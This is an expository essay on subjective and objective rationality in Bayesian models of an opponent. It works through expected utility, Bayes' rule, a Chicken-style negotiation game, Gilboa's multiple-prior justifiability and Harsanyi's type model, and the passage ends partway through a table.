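# Subjective and objective rationality in Bayesian models of an opponent

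## Expected utility, beliefs and models of an opponent

A negotiator, bidder or game player usually has to act before knowing what the other side will do. In the Bayesian approach, the player assigns probabilities to the other side's possible actions, chooses the action that is best on average under those probabilities, and revises them as it observes more. The chosen action is *subjectively rational* because it is best given the player's own beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, it may be a poor reply to what the other side actually does. An action is *objectively rational* if it is best given the other side's actual behaviour.

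The first question is which probabilities determine whether a reply to an opponent is rational: the player's own, those that the player's evidence supports, or those that describe how the opponent actually acts. The second is what the player may assume about the opponent. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, reports that game theorists conventionally assume that all players are rational in the same sense and know this of each other. But some opponents are computer systems whose behaviour came from training, and nobody specified their preferences. It is not obvious that a player may model such a system as maximising anything.

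An "opponent" here is any party being modelled, hostile or not. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace the term "opponent modelling" to early work on competitive games such as chess. Researchers kept using it for modelling other parties in general, including partners.

### Utility, credence and expected utility

A *utility* is a number that measures how strongly someone prefers an outcome. It is not an amount of money, and the preferences it measures need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who prefers giving to charity over lavish dinners. For that person, giving has a higher utility than the dinners.

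Decision theorists use lotteries to assign utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff describe the same preferences. Two people's utilities therefore do not share a scale, and comparing them cannot show which person would enjoy Bangkok more.

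A *credence* is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain, and should have 0.2 in its staying dry, because credences in possibilities that exclude each other and leave nothing out ought to sum to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates the reason with bets. A person with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation would pay $75 for a ticket that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket wins, so the person spends $105 to get $100. (The argument assumes that people bet in line with their credences, which someone who hates gambling may not do.)

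The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here *a* is the action, the sum runs over the outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of *o* if the player takes *a*, and U(o) is the utility of *o*. In a standard example, a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella gives rain a probability of 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, getting wet has a utility of 0, and a dry walk with free hands has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

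The distances between the utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose getting wet is worth 2, carrying the umbrella 4, and staying dry without it 8. The order has not changed, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it.

The formula doesn't specify where the probabilities come from. They can be the chooser's own degrees of belief, the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants, or objective chances, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rational choice allows all three. The walker's 0.6 might be a hunch or a figure that the weather records support. The dispute about what makes a reply to an opponent rational is over whose probabilities to use in the formula.

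### Policies and opponent models

When the uncertainty is about another player, the probabilities must describe how that player acts. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each of a player's actions in every situation the player can be in. For example, if a driver lets merging cars in seven times out of ten, the driver's policy for that situation is 0.7 for letting them in and 0.3 for driving on. Game theorists call much the same thing a "strategy".

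*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines a policy as any mapping from situations to action probabilities, "even if it is not optimal". A policy need not come with preferences either. A language model is a policy in this sense, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains: the text so far is the situation, the next token (a word or a piece of a word) is the action, and the model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training produced those probabilities. A *learned system* is one whose policy came from training and which nobody wrote down as the maximisation of a stated utility function.

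An *opponent model* is a player's probabilistic description of how its opponent will act. In Albrecht and Stone's general form, a model is a function that takes some of the observed history and returns a prediction. For example, a driver who has seen the same van give way on eight mornings out of ten, and so expects it to give way tomorrow with probability 0.8, has a simple opponent model. Some models instead predict a class of behaviour, such as "defensive" or "aggressive", and the player can then pick a reply it knows works well against that class.

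### The insist-or-yield game

Suppose two parties negotiate over a gain of 4 units. Each must either insist on the larger share or yield, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. If both insist, the talks fail and both get nothing. If one insists and the other yields, the one that insists gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both yield, each gets 2. For simplicity, each party's utility equals the number of units it gets. In each cell below, the player's utility comes first.

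| | Opponent insists | Opponent yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Player insists** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Player yields** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

The payoffs are ordered as in Chicken, a standard game in the field. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) also uses Chicken as an example.

What the player should do depends on the probability that the opponent yields. Call it *q*. Insisting brings 3 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 3q. Yielding brings 2 with probability q and 1 with probability 1 − q, so it is worth 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. Insisting is better when

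3q > 1 + q, that is, when q > 1/2.

With q = 0.7, insisting is worth 2.1 and yielding 1.7. With q = 0.3, the values are 0.9 and 1.3. With q = 1/2, both are worth 1.5, so the player may do either.

A *best response* to an opponent's policy is an action (or policy) with the highest expected utility against that policy. Insisting is the best response to an opponent that yields with probability 0.7. To compute a best response, a player needs some estimate of the opponent's policy, and the main use of an opponent model is to provide one.

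The threshold depends on the payoffs. If failed talks leave each side with −2 instead of 0, insisting is worth 3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2, and it beats yielding only when q exceeds 3/4. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a study of language models as opponent modellers, uses a game in which one side gains 1 if the two moves match and loses 1 if they differ, and the other side's payoffs are the reverse. The best response in that game changes at a forecast of 1/2, as it does in the table above, but here because the gain from a match equals the loss from a mismatch.

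The calculation also takes q to be the same whichever action the player chooses. This assumption is reasonable when the opponent moves independently, but it fails in cases like Newcomb's problem, where a fairly reliable predictor has forecast the player's choice and acted on the forecast. The player's choice is then evidence of what the predictor did. Decision theorists disagree about the right calculation in such cases, but their rival definitions of expected utility give the same answer when the player's action is independent of the opponent's, as it is in the insist-or-yield game.

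### Nash equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* informally defines it as a situation in which each player's action is optimal given its beliefs about the others' choices, and those beliefs are correct. In equilibrium, then, the action that is best according to a player's beliefs is also best in fact.

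The insist-or-yield game has three equilibria. In the first, the player insists and the opponent yields. Switching alone would lower the player's payoff from 3 to 2 and the opponent's from 1 to 0. In the second, the roles are reversed. In the third, each yields with probability 1/2, which makes insisting and yielding equally good for both. Both yielding for certain is not an equilibrium, because either could then raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by insisting.

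Knowing the three equilibria does not settle what the player should do. If the player and the opponent each expect the equilibrium in which they alone insist, both insist and both get nothing. The player therefore still needs a belief about this particular opponent. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, similarly criticizes equilibrium play for ignoring what the player has already seen of the opponent, which can be very useful against weak opponents.

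### Bayes' rule

*Bayes' rule* gives the credence that a player should have in a hypothesis *h* once it has seen evidence *e*:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

P(h) is the *prior*, the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence. P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(e) is the overall probability of the evidence, the sum of P(e | h) · P(h) over all the hypotheses. P(h | e) is the *posterior*, the credence in the hypothesis after the evidence.

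Suppose the player thinks that its opponent follows one of two policies. A soft opponent yields with probability 0.8 and a hard one with probability 0.2, and the player's prior is 0.5 for each. Before the first round there are four possibilities:

- soft and yields, 0.4
- soft and insists, 0.1
- hard and yields, 0.1
- hard and insists, 0.4

Now the opponent yields. Following the steps in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology, the player sets the credences for the two possibilities in which the opponent insists to zero, then scales up the other two, 0.4 and 0.1, until they sum to 1. The credence that the opponent is soft becomes 0.8, and that it is hard, 0.2. Bayes' rule gives the same credence that the opponent is soft, since 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8.

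The probability that the opponent yields again in the next round is the weighted average over the two policies, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This is above 1/2, so the player should insist. If the opponent had insisted in the first round, the probability would have been 0.32 and the player should yield, so with a prior this even, a single observation determines the player's best choice.

Ganzfried restates a theorem that justifies reducing two quite different opponents to one number: the expected payoff against a probability distribution over opponent policies equals the expected payoff against the mean of that distribution. For a single move, the player needs only q. In games with several moves, the mean must be taken over complete plans of play, because averaging the action probabilities separately at each decision point can give a wrong value.

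A player with no particular hypotheses about the opponent can predict its actions by counting them. The player starts with the same count for each action, say 1, and adds 1 each time the opponent takes that action. Each action's predicted probability is its share of the total count. After three rounds of yielding and one of insisting, the counts are 4 and 2, so the predicted probability of yielding is 4/6, or about 0.67. Ganzfried describes this procedure for games in which players see each other's moves. It is Bayes' rule applied to a particular prior over all possible values of q, and it assumes that the opponent's policy stays the same from round to round.

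An opponent that is itself learning does not fit that assumption. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out, when players model each other, each has to estimate what the others will do, what the others guess it will do, and so on indefinitely. The economist John Harsanyi handled such hierarchies with the notion of a player's "type".

### Computing expected utility and acting as if

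One way to predict an opponent is to attribute beliefs and utilities to it and work out which action they favour. The claim that the opponent "maximises expected utility" then has two readings. On the stronger reading, the opponent holds probabilities and utilities in some form, calculates the expected utility of each action and takes the action with the highest. On the weaker reading, it only acts as if it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory uses the careful wording that an agent "can be represented as maximising expected utility", which is possible if its preferences satisfy certain axioms.

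A program could play the insist-or-yield game by insisting if the other side has yielded in more than half of the rounds so far, and yielding otherwise. It would contain only two counters, with no utilities or beliefs. But it would act the same way as an expected utility maximiser that had the payoffs in the table and used the past frequency of yielding as its credence that the other side will yield.

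Prediction needs only the weaker reading. A player that faces the program wants to know q, and it gets the same q whether it pictures two counters or a calculating negotiator. Sugden describes economists who take this view of rational choice theory as a whole: its purpose is to predict behaviour, and if the predictions are good, that is all the justification its assumptions need. (Sugden himself is after something else, namely how rational agents ought to choose.)

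The weaker reading can still be false. Suppose that each side now loses 2 if talks fail, and that the player has yielded in 60% of past rounds. A maximiser with the new payoffs would insist only if that share were above 3/4, so a player that models the program as a maximiser expects it to yield, and insists. But the program still uses its threshold of one half, so it insists too, and both sides lose 2. The as-if description had fitted every move the program made in the old game.

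## What subjective and objective rationality mean

The player who insisted against the two-counter program made the best choice given its beliefs, but lost 2 when yielding would have gained 1. Decision theorists would call this choice subjectively but not objectively rational. However, they don't all define these terms the same way, so a choice can be objectively rational by one author's definition but not by another's.

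### Simon's distinction

The political scientist Herbert Simon used both terms in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), his study of how people in organisations make decisions. He called a decision *objectively rational* if it is in fact the best means to given ends in a given situation, and *subjectively rational* if it is the best means as far as the decision-maker knows. A patient who takes a useless medicine, believing that it works, is rational only in the subjective sense.

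Simon thought that actual behaviour falls short of objective rationality in at least three ways. People know only part of what will follow from each choice, predict imperfectly how much they will value the results, and think of only a few of the possible actions. In the insist-or-yield game, the player has just two actions, knows what every outcome is worth, and is ignorant only about the opponent.

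It is less clear where a player's information belongs in this scheme. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon remarked that one could equally well treat the state of information as a characteristic of the decision-maker or of the environment. This choice can affect whether a player counts as rational. In 1976 Simon called behaviour "substantively rational" if it suits the actor's goals "within the limits imposed by given conditions and constraints". A player that makes the best of a short and misleading record of its opponent's moves is substantively rational if the given conditions include the shortness of the record, but not if they include only the facts about the opponent.

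Simon (1986), in *Rationality in Psychology and Economics*, wrote that we must distinguish the real world from the actor's perception of it and reasoning about it. But what the actor's information supports, whether or not the actor believes it, lies between the two.

### Belief, evidence and fact

Moral philosophers distinguish three senses of what a person ought to do, which Derek Parfit calls *belief-relative*, *evidence-relative* and *fact-relative*. In the belief-relative sense, the best action is the one with the highest expected utility under the person's own probabilities, and this is subjective rationality. An action is *evidence-rational* if it has the highest expected utility under the probabilities that the person's evidence supports. In the fact-relative sense, the best action is the one that is best given how things are.

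In a case that Frank Jackson published in 1991, the best choice given the evidence differs from the best choice given the facts. A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient and the other will kill him, and the doctor has no way to tell which is which. Suppose a cure has a utility of 10, relief 8 and death −1,000. Drug A then has an expected utility of 8, while B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495, so the doctor should clearly prescribe A.

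Yet she knows that either B or C would turn out better than A. Unlike the patient with the useless medicine, she does the right thing without being mistaken about the facts. Jackson concluded that the sense of "ought" that guides action must depend on what is available to the agent. A defender of the fact-relative sense can reply that when the doctor telephones the laboratory, she wants to know which drug cures the patient, not which drug her present evidence favours. That is true, but it only explains why she should look for more evidence if she can. It doesn't help her choose a drug when she can't get any more.

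The same thing can happen with an opponent. In a version of the insist-or-yield game with a third action, the player can also make a moderate demand, which brings it 2.6 if the opponent yields and 0.8 if the opponent insists. On the player's evidence, the opponent is equally likely to be one that always yields or one that always insists. The moderate demand then has an expected payoff of 1.7, compared with 1.5 for either insisting or yielding. But insisting would bring 3 against an opponent that always yields, and yielding would bring 1 against one that always insists. The player should make the moderate demand, even though it knows this is not the best response to either opponent.

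### Three probabilities for one opponent

In the original two-action game, suppose the player believes that the opponent will yield with probability 0.7, because the opponent sounded hesitant on the telephone. The player also has a record of eight earlier rounds, in which the opponent yielded three times and insisted five. The counting procedure from the previous section, starting from 1 for each action, gives counts of 4 and 6, so the record supports a probability of 0.4 for yielding. The opponent's actual policy is to yield with probability 0.3.

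| Source of the probability | q | Value of insisting | Value of yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's belief | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| The record | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| The opponent's policy | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Insisting is subjectively rational here, but neither evidence-rational nor objectively rational. It lowers the player's average payoff per round by 0.4, from 1.3 to 0.9.

If the belief and the record stay the same but the opponent's true probability of yielding is 0.8, insisting is worth 2.4 and yielding 1.8. The record was misleading, because an opponent with this policy yields in three or fewer of eight rounds only about 1% of the time. A player who trusts the hesitant voice now does better, by 0.6 per round, than one who goes by the record. Insisting is both subjectively and objectively rational, but it is still not evidence-rational, because judged by the record its expected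 payoff was 0.2 lower than that of yielding. An ill-founded belief can therefore lead to the better choice without becoming well founded.

The 0.4 also depends on the starting counts. A player who starts with 5 for yielding and 1 for insisting, perhaps because most people it has dealt with yielded, ends with counts of 8 and 6. It then puts the probability that its opponent will yield at 8/14, or about 0.57, so it should insist. Both players have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same eight rounds. Unless the evidence favours one set of starting counts, "the probability that the evidence supports" may be a range rather than a single number.

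### The opponent's policy and its next move

The phrase "best in fact" is also ambiguous. It could mean best given the opponent's policy, or best given the move the opponent is about to make. If the opponent yields with probability 0.3, yielding is the best response to its policy and earns 1.3 per round on average. But in the rounds when the opponent yields, three out of ten on average, insisting would have earned 3 instead of 2. A player who foresaw every move would therefore average 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 per round.

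"Objectively rational" here means rational given the opponent's policy. A player with a perfect opponent model knows that policy but not which action the opponent will randomly draw from it, so it would be odd to fault the player for the result of the draw. Likewise, a player who wins a round by insisting against an opponent that nearly always insists has had good luck.

The two readings give the same result when the opponent's policy is deterministic, as it is for opponents that always yield or always insist. They differ for an opponent that decides each round by tossing a fair coin. The moderate demand is objectively rational against that opponent because its expected payoff is 1.7, compared with 1.5 for the alternatives, but it is never the best reply to the move the opponent actually makes.

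How much of an opponent's behavior is left to chance depends on what counts as part of its situation. For example, a program that yields 30% of the time may choose its moves with a pseudo-random number generator, which computes random-looking numbers from a stored starting value. Only someone who knows this value can predict every move. The sensible convention is to leave the value out of the situation if no player could observe it.

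### Convincing others

In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) use Simon's two terms for a different distinction. They call a choice objectively rational if the decision-maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the decision-maker that it is wrong.

They liken being able to convince others to having a proof. The proof of an objectively rational preference starts only from things that people accept, such as scientific facts and statistical findings, and proceeds by logic, mathematics and the axioms of decision theory. A person's preferences are subjectively rational if no inconsistency follows from all of them taken together.

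For Gilboa, "objective" in this sense means that others can be expected to agree, not that a claim is true. Gilboa and colleagues say that "intersubjective" would be more precise, and they note that Simon's objectivity is more classical and refers to the experimenter's judgement. Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, explains the idea with two people who each estimate that a room is 10 metres wide. Their agreement could be a coincidence, and ten strangers would probably not all give the same figure. If a tape measure along the wall shows 10 metres, the measurement is objective because one can expect the strangers to agree too.

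His example of a choice is smoking. By the early 2010s, the evidence could convince almost any reasonable person that someone who only wants to live as long as possible should not smoke. No comparable evidence showed that using a mobile phone was right or wrong, so a person with the same aim could use one or avoid it and be subjectively rational either way.

Such choices can be called *justifiable to others*, to distinguish this notion from Simon's. A player who insists because the opponent sounded hesitant would struggle to justify that choice to others, though the hunch may still be useful. Gilboa imagines a juror who distrusts the defendant in a murder trial but votes to acquit because the prosecution has not established guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The same juror forbids his daughter to go on a date with the man. In court he must have reasons that others can accept, but in a private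 decision he may also rely on an impression he could never prove.

By Gilboa's test, people are irrational if an analysis of their own choices embarrasses them. They need not be embarrassed by an analysis that relies on information they did not have, or by failing to play chess perfectly, which no person or computer has worked out how to do. Telling the player afterwards that the opponent's true probability of yielding was 0.3 does not show that insisting was irrational. Pointing to the eight-round record might show it, because the player had the record all along. For this player, Gilboa's test is closer to the evidence-relative standard than to the fact-relative one.

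### Sets of priors

Gilboa and colleagues formalize the two notions using a *set of priors*, a collection of probability distributions instead of a single one. The motivation goes back to Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 described people choosing between bets on two urns. One urn has equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other has an unknown mixture of the two. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether they bet on red or black, and no single probability of drawing red from the second urn is consistent with both preferences.

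In the insist-or-yield game a prior is just a value of q. Suppose that what the player can establish about the opponent is compatible with any q from 0.3 to 0.8. For any two actions *f* and *g*, the *unanimity rule*, which comes from the economist Truman Bewley, counts *f* as at least as good as *g* if

EU_p(f) ≥ EU_p(g) for every prior p in the set.

This is the formal version of being justifiable to others. A person who favours any prior in the set must agree that *f* is no worse. Often, however, neither action passes:

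| | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player insists** | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| **Player yields** | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Yielding is better at one end of the range and insisting at the other, so the player cannot justify either. It still has to do something. The *maxmin rule*, which Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, compares the worst cases. It counts *f* as at least as good as *g* if

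min EU_p(f) ≥ min EU_p(g),

where each minimum is over all the priors in the set. Insisting is worth at least 0.9 and yielding at least 1.3, so the maxmin player yields. Gilboa and colleagues use this rule for subjective rationality. Where the set contains only one prior, both rules reduce to ordinary expected utility.

More evidence can let a player justify a choice that it could not justify before. Faro and Lefort (2019), in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*, extend the model by applying Bayes' rule to each prior in the set separately. Take the soft and hard opponents from the previous section, which yield with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If the player's credence that the opponent is soft may be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, then q ranges from 0.38 to 0.62. Neither action is justifiable to others, and under maxmin the player yields. After the opponent yields once, the credence that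 it is soft ranges from about 0.63 to 0.90, and q from about 0.58 to 0.74. Insisting is now the better action under every prior in the set, so the player can justify it to anyone who accepts the initial range.

### Consistency and Caution

The unanimity rule and the maxmin rule could use unrelated sets of priors. Gilboa and colleagues connect them with two conditions. *Consistency* requires that if *f* is justifiable over *g*, the decision-maker chooses *f* over *g* or is indifferent. Otherwise, the decision-maker could be shown to be wrong. *Caution* requires that if an uncertain action is not justifiable over some certain outcome, the decision-maker regards the certain outcome as at least as good.

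The two conditions and transitivity are enough to produce the verdict in the game. A hypothetical third party offers the player a sure payment of 1 in place of the negotiation.

1. Yielding is worth at least 1.3 under every prior, so it is justifiable over the payment. By Consistency, the player must rate yielding at least as highly as the payment.
2. Insisting is worth only 0.9 if q = 0.3, so it is not justifiable over the payment. By Caution, the player must rate the payment at least as highly as insisting.
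3. By transitivity, the player must rate yielding at least as highly as insisting.

Repeating the argument with a slightly larger payment, say 1.1, shows that the preference for yielding is strict. Gilboa and colleagues prove more generally that, given their other axioms, Consistency and Caution hold exactly when one utility function and one set of priors represent both the justifiable preferences, by unanimity, and the actual choices, by maxmin. They also show that with a slightly stronger form of Caution, in which the certain outcome must be strictly better, they need only assume that the choices are complete, transitive and continuous.

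The other axioms treat the two kinds of preference differently. In ordinary expected utility theory, a person who is indifferent between two actions must also be indifferent between either of them and a coin toss that decides which to take. Gilboa and colleagues do not require this of choices that lack a justification. Suppose one action gives a payoff of 1 if the opponent yields, another gives 1 if the opponent insists, and the player knows nothing about q. The player may be indifferent between the two actions. But tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an expected payoff of 1/2 whatever the opponent does, and a player who dislikes relying on an unknown q can reasonably prefer the coin toss.

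### How severe is maxmin?

Consistency is hard to object to, but Gilboa and colleagues themselves call Caution "a much more demanding assumption". They acknowledge the frequent complaint that it is unreasonable to judge an action by its worst case.

The insist-or-yield game supports the complaint. If *a* is the lowest value of q in the set, insisting is worth at least 3*a* and yielding at least 1 + *a*. The maxmin player therefore insists only if *a* is above 1/2, whatever the highest value is. Suppose q could be anything from 0.49 to 1. The worst cases are 1.47 for insisting and 1.49 for yielding, so the player yields. This avoids an expected loss of 0.02 if q is 0.49, but gives up a gain of 1 if q is 1.

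Without Caution, Consistency still requires the priors behind the player's choices to come from the set behind its justifications, but the player need not use all of them. For example, it might use only those from 0.55 to 0.7 and insist. If its choices must also satisfy the full independence axiom, which the coin-toss example put in doubt, it has to pick a single prior from the set. It is then an ordinary Bayesian that insists with a prior of 0.7 and yields with a prior of 0.4, and nobody can prove it wrong in either case. This fits the mobile phone example better than maxmin does, because both choices there were subjectively rational. Caution permits the player in the game only one choice, so it requires much more than the informal idea that others cannot convince the player of a mistake.

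Choosing the range also takes judgement. Gilboa and colleagues compare deciding what counts as hard evidence with choosing a significance level in statistics, the threshold at which a researcher treats a result as established. A player who excluded values of q below 0.51 as too far-fetched could justify insisting, at least to people who excluded the same values.

Even with these adjustments, justifiability differs from Simon's objective rationality. Suppose the range is again 0.3 to 0.8. If the opponent's true probability of yielding is 0.8, insisting is objectively rational, and if it is 0.3, yielding is. The unanimity rule and the maxmin rule each give the same verdict in both cases, because they depend on the range and not on the true probability. An action can also be justifiable to everyone and still be a poor reply. If all the accepted evidence puts q between 0.55 and 0.8 but q is actually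 0.3, the player can convince anyone that it should insist, but it will lose 0.4 per round by doing so.

### Is subjective rationality too weak?

In the ordinary Bayesian sense, a player is subjectively rational if they have a single belief and choose what is best given that belief. This may seem too weak a requirement, because insisting and yielding can each be rational, depending on which side of the 1/2 threshold the player's belief falls.

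Experience need not help either. Suppose a player starts out certain that its opponent is soft. The opponent then insists ten times in a row, which a soft opponent would do about once in ten million sequences. The player gave zero credence to the opponent being hard, and Bayes' rule can't raise a credence of zero. So the player keeps insisting and getting nothing, and it is subjectively rational every time. Gilboa makes a similar point about juries. If the jurors took their prior from the defendant's mother, who puts the probability of his guilt at zero, no evidence could convict him. If they took it from someone who dislikes him, very little evidence would be enough.

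Subjective rationality does rule out some choices. If the moderate demand instead brought 2.2 when the opponent yields and 0.7 when it insists, no belief would make it the best choice, because yielding would be better whenever q is below 0.6 and insisting would be better whenever q is above about 0.47. Subjective rationality rules out more when it covers several choices. In the version of the game where each side loses 2 if talks fail, insisting is best only if q is above 3/4. No q can justify both insisting in that version and yielding in the original, against the same opponent and with no new information in between, because q would have to be both above 3/4 and below 1/2.

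A more direct reply is that subjective rationality is a standard for choices, and beliefs have to meet a separate standard. Suppose two players have seen the eight-round record, and both insist against the opponent with q = 0.3. One believes that q is 0.7. The other believes that it is 0.4 and insists anyway. They lose the same amount but make different mistakes. The first should have paid attention to the record, and would then have yielded. The second already took the record into account, so rereading it wouldn't help; the mistake was to insist despite that belief. Under a single standard for belief and choice together, both players would fail, but we couldn't tell what either should change.

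This reply seems right about how to evaluate players, but it helps less with predicting an opponent, because the predictor can't see the opponent's beliefs. Someone who knows only that the opponent is subjectively rational can't tell whether it will insist or yield, since each choice is rational under some belief. A prediction therefore needs a further assumption about what the opponent believes. Game theorists have usually made one by deriving all the players' beliefs from a common prior.

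## Harsanyi's model: opponents as types with a shared prior

A negotiator may not know what the other side stands to lose if the talks fail. The other side's choice depends on that loss, so the negotiator needs a belief about it. But the choice also depends on what the other side thinks the negotiator stands to lose, so the negotiator needs a belief about that belief, and so on without end. A game has *incomplete information* if some players do not fully know its rules, such as the payoffs, the available actions or what the other players know. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) blamed this regress of beliefs for the slow progress of the theory of such games.

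A player's first-order belief is a probability distribution over the opponent's possible payoffs. The player's second-order belief is a distribution over the opponent's possible first-order beliefs, and each higher-order belief is a distribution over the opponent's possible beliefs one order below. Harsanyi accepted that mathematicians could define all these distributions, but he thought any model built on them would be extremely cumbersome. He proposed to derive them all from a single distribution that every player knows.

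Harsanyi first reduced every kind of ignorance to ignorance about payoffs. For example, a player may not know whether its opponent can walk out of the talks. In the model, every opponent can walk out, but doing so has a hugely negative payoff for any opponent that in reality cannot. Such an opponent will never choose to walk out, so the player's uncertainty about what its opponent can do becomes uncertainty about the opponent's payoff from walking out.

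### Types and the draw

A player's *type* is everything private to it that affects its choice, including its payoffs and its beliefs about the other players. Each player knows its own type but not the others' types. In later AI work, a "type" is often just a candidate policy.

Harsanyi then supposed that chance draws all the types before play begins, from a probability distribution that every player knows. In his example, two firms compete on price. Chance determines each firm's costs, its financial resources and how much it learns about its rival. Each firm sees only the results that concern itself, but both know the probability of every combination.

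With this change, the firms have *complete but imperfect* information, like card players who know the deck and the rules but not each other's hands. Game theorists already knew how to analyse such games.

In the insist-or-yield game, suppose that each player is either ordinary, with the payoffs used so far, or tough. A tough player has another deal waiting, so it gets 2 instead of 0 if both sides insist. The prior might be as follows:

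| | Opponent tough | Opponent ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| **Player tough** | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Player ordinary** | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Once a player knows its own type, it applies Bayes' rule. An ordinary player uses the second row, whose entries sum to 0.8, and gives its opponent a probability of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 of being tough. A tough player uses the first row and gets 0.5. The two types start from the same prior but reach different beliefs because the players' types are correlated. Perhaps other deals are easier to find in some years, so a player that has one should think its opponent is more likely to have one too.

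The second-order beliefs come from the same table. An ordinary player is 87.5% confident that its opponent is ordinary, in which case the opponent gives a probability of 0.125 to the player being tough. It is 12.5% confident that its opponent is tough, in which case the opponent gives that a probability of 0.5. All higher-order beliefs can be calculated in the same way, so the four numbers in the table replace an infinite list of beliefs.

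Harsanyi's method spares the analyst from writing out the hierarchy of beliefs, but it does not entirely remove the regress. Hammond, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* (1996), points out that a complete description of a player's type must cover its beliefs about the other players' types, which include beliefs of their own. He regards the resulting circularity as unavoidable.

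### Expected utility and Bayesian equilibrium

In Harsanyi's model a player's strategy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every type the player might have. With two players *i* and *j*, the expected utility of action *a* for player *i* of type *t_i* is

EU_i(a | t_i) = Σ P(t_j | t_i) · U_i(a, s_j(t_j); t_i, t_j)

The sum runs over the opponent's possible types *t_j*. P(t_j | t_i) is the probability of the opponent's type given the player's own, derived from the shared prior. The strategy *s_j* specifies what the opponent does if its type is *t_j*, and U_i is the player's resulting utility, averaged over the opponent's actions if the strategy is random.

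A *Bayesian equilibrium* is a combination of such strategies, one for each player, in which every type of every player maximises this expected utility given the other players' strategies. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game that begins with the draw. Harsanyi showed that a player can instead choose the strategy that is best on average before the draw, because it will also be best for each type, except possibly types with probability zero.

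### An equilibrium with tough players

Now suppose that the players' types are independent and that each player is tough with probability 0.2. A tough player should insist no matter what it believes about its opponent, because insisting gives it 2 rather than 1 if the opponent insists, and 3 rather than 2 if the opponent yields.

Ordinary players are harder to predict. If they all yielded, the opponent would yield with probability 0.8, and an ordinary player would do better to insist, for 2.4 instead of 1.8. If they all insisted, nobody would ever yield, and an ordinary player would do better to yield, for 1 instead of 0. So if both players follow the same strategy, ordinary players must sometimes insist and sometimes yield, which is rational only if both actions are equally good. This requires the overall probability of yielding, *q*, to be 1/2. If an ordinary player yields with probability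 *y*, then

q = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × y = 1/2, so y = 0.625.

An ordinary player expects 1.5 from either action, and a tough one expects 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5.

A larger share of tough players does not make insistence more common until that share passes one half. If it rises to 0.4, ordinary players yield with probability 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and q is still 1/2. Once more than half of the players are tough, all the ordinary ones yield and q falls below 1/2.

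An ordinary player yields with a probability of exactly 0.625 even though it is indifferent between yielding and not yielding. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) summarises an explanation of such exact probabilities that Harsanyi offered in 1973. If each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways that only that player knows, almost every player has one best action and nobody needs to randomise. The 0.625 is then the proportion of ordinary players for whom yielding is slightly better.

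### What a player can still get wrong

In this equilibrium, a player is right about how likely each type is, because the prior is shared and the draw follows it. It is also right about what each type does, because ordinary opponents really do yield with probability 0.625. It can be wrong only about which type it is facing:

| An ordinary player faces | q | Value of insisting | Value of yielding |
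|---|---|---|---|
| A tough opponent | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An ordinary opponent | 0.625 | 1.875 | 1.625 |
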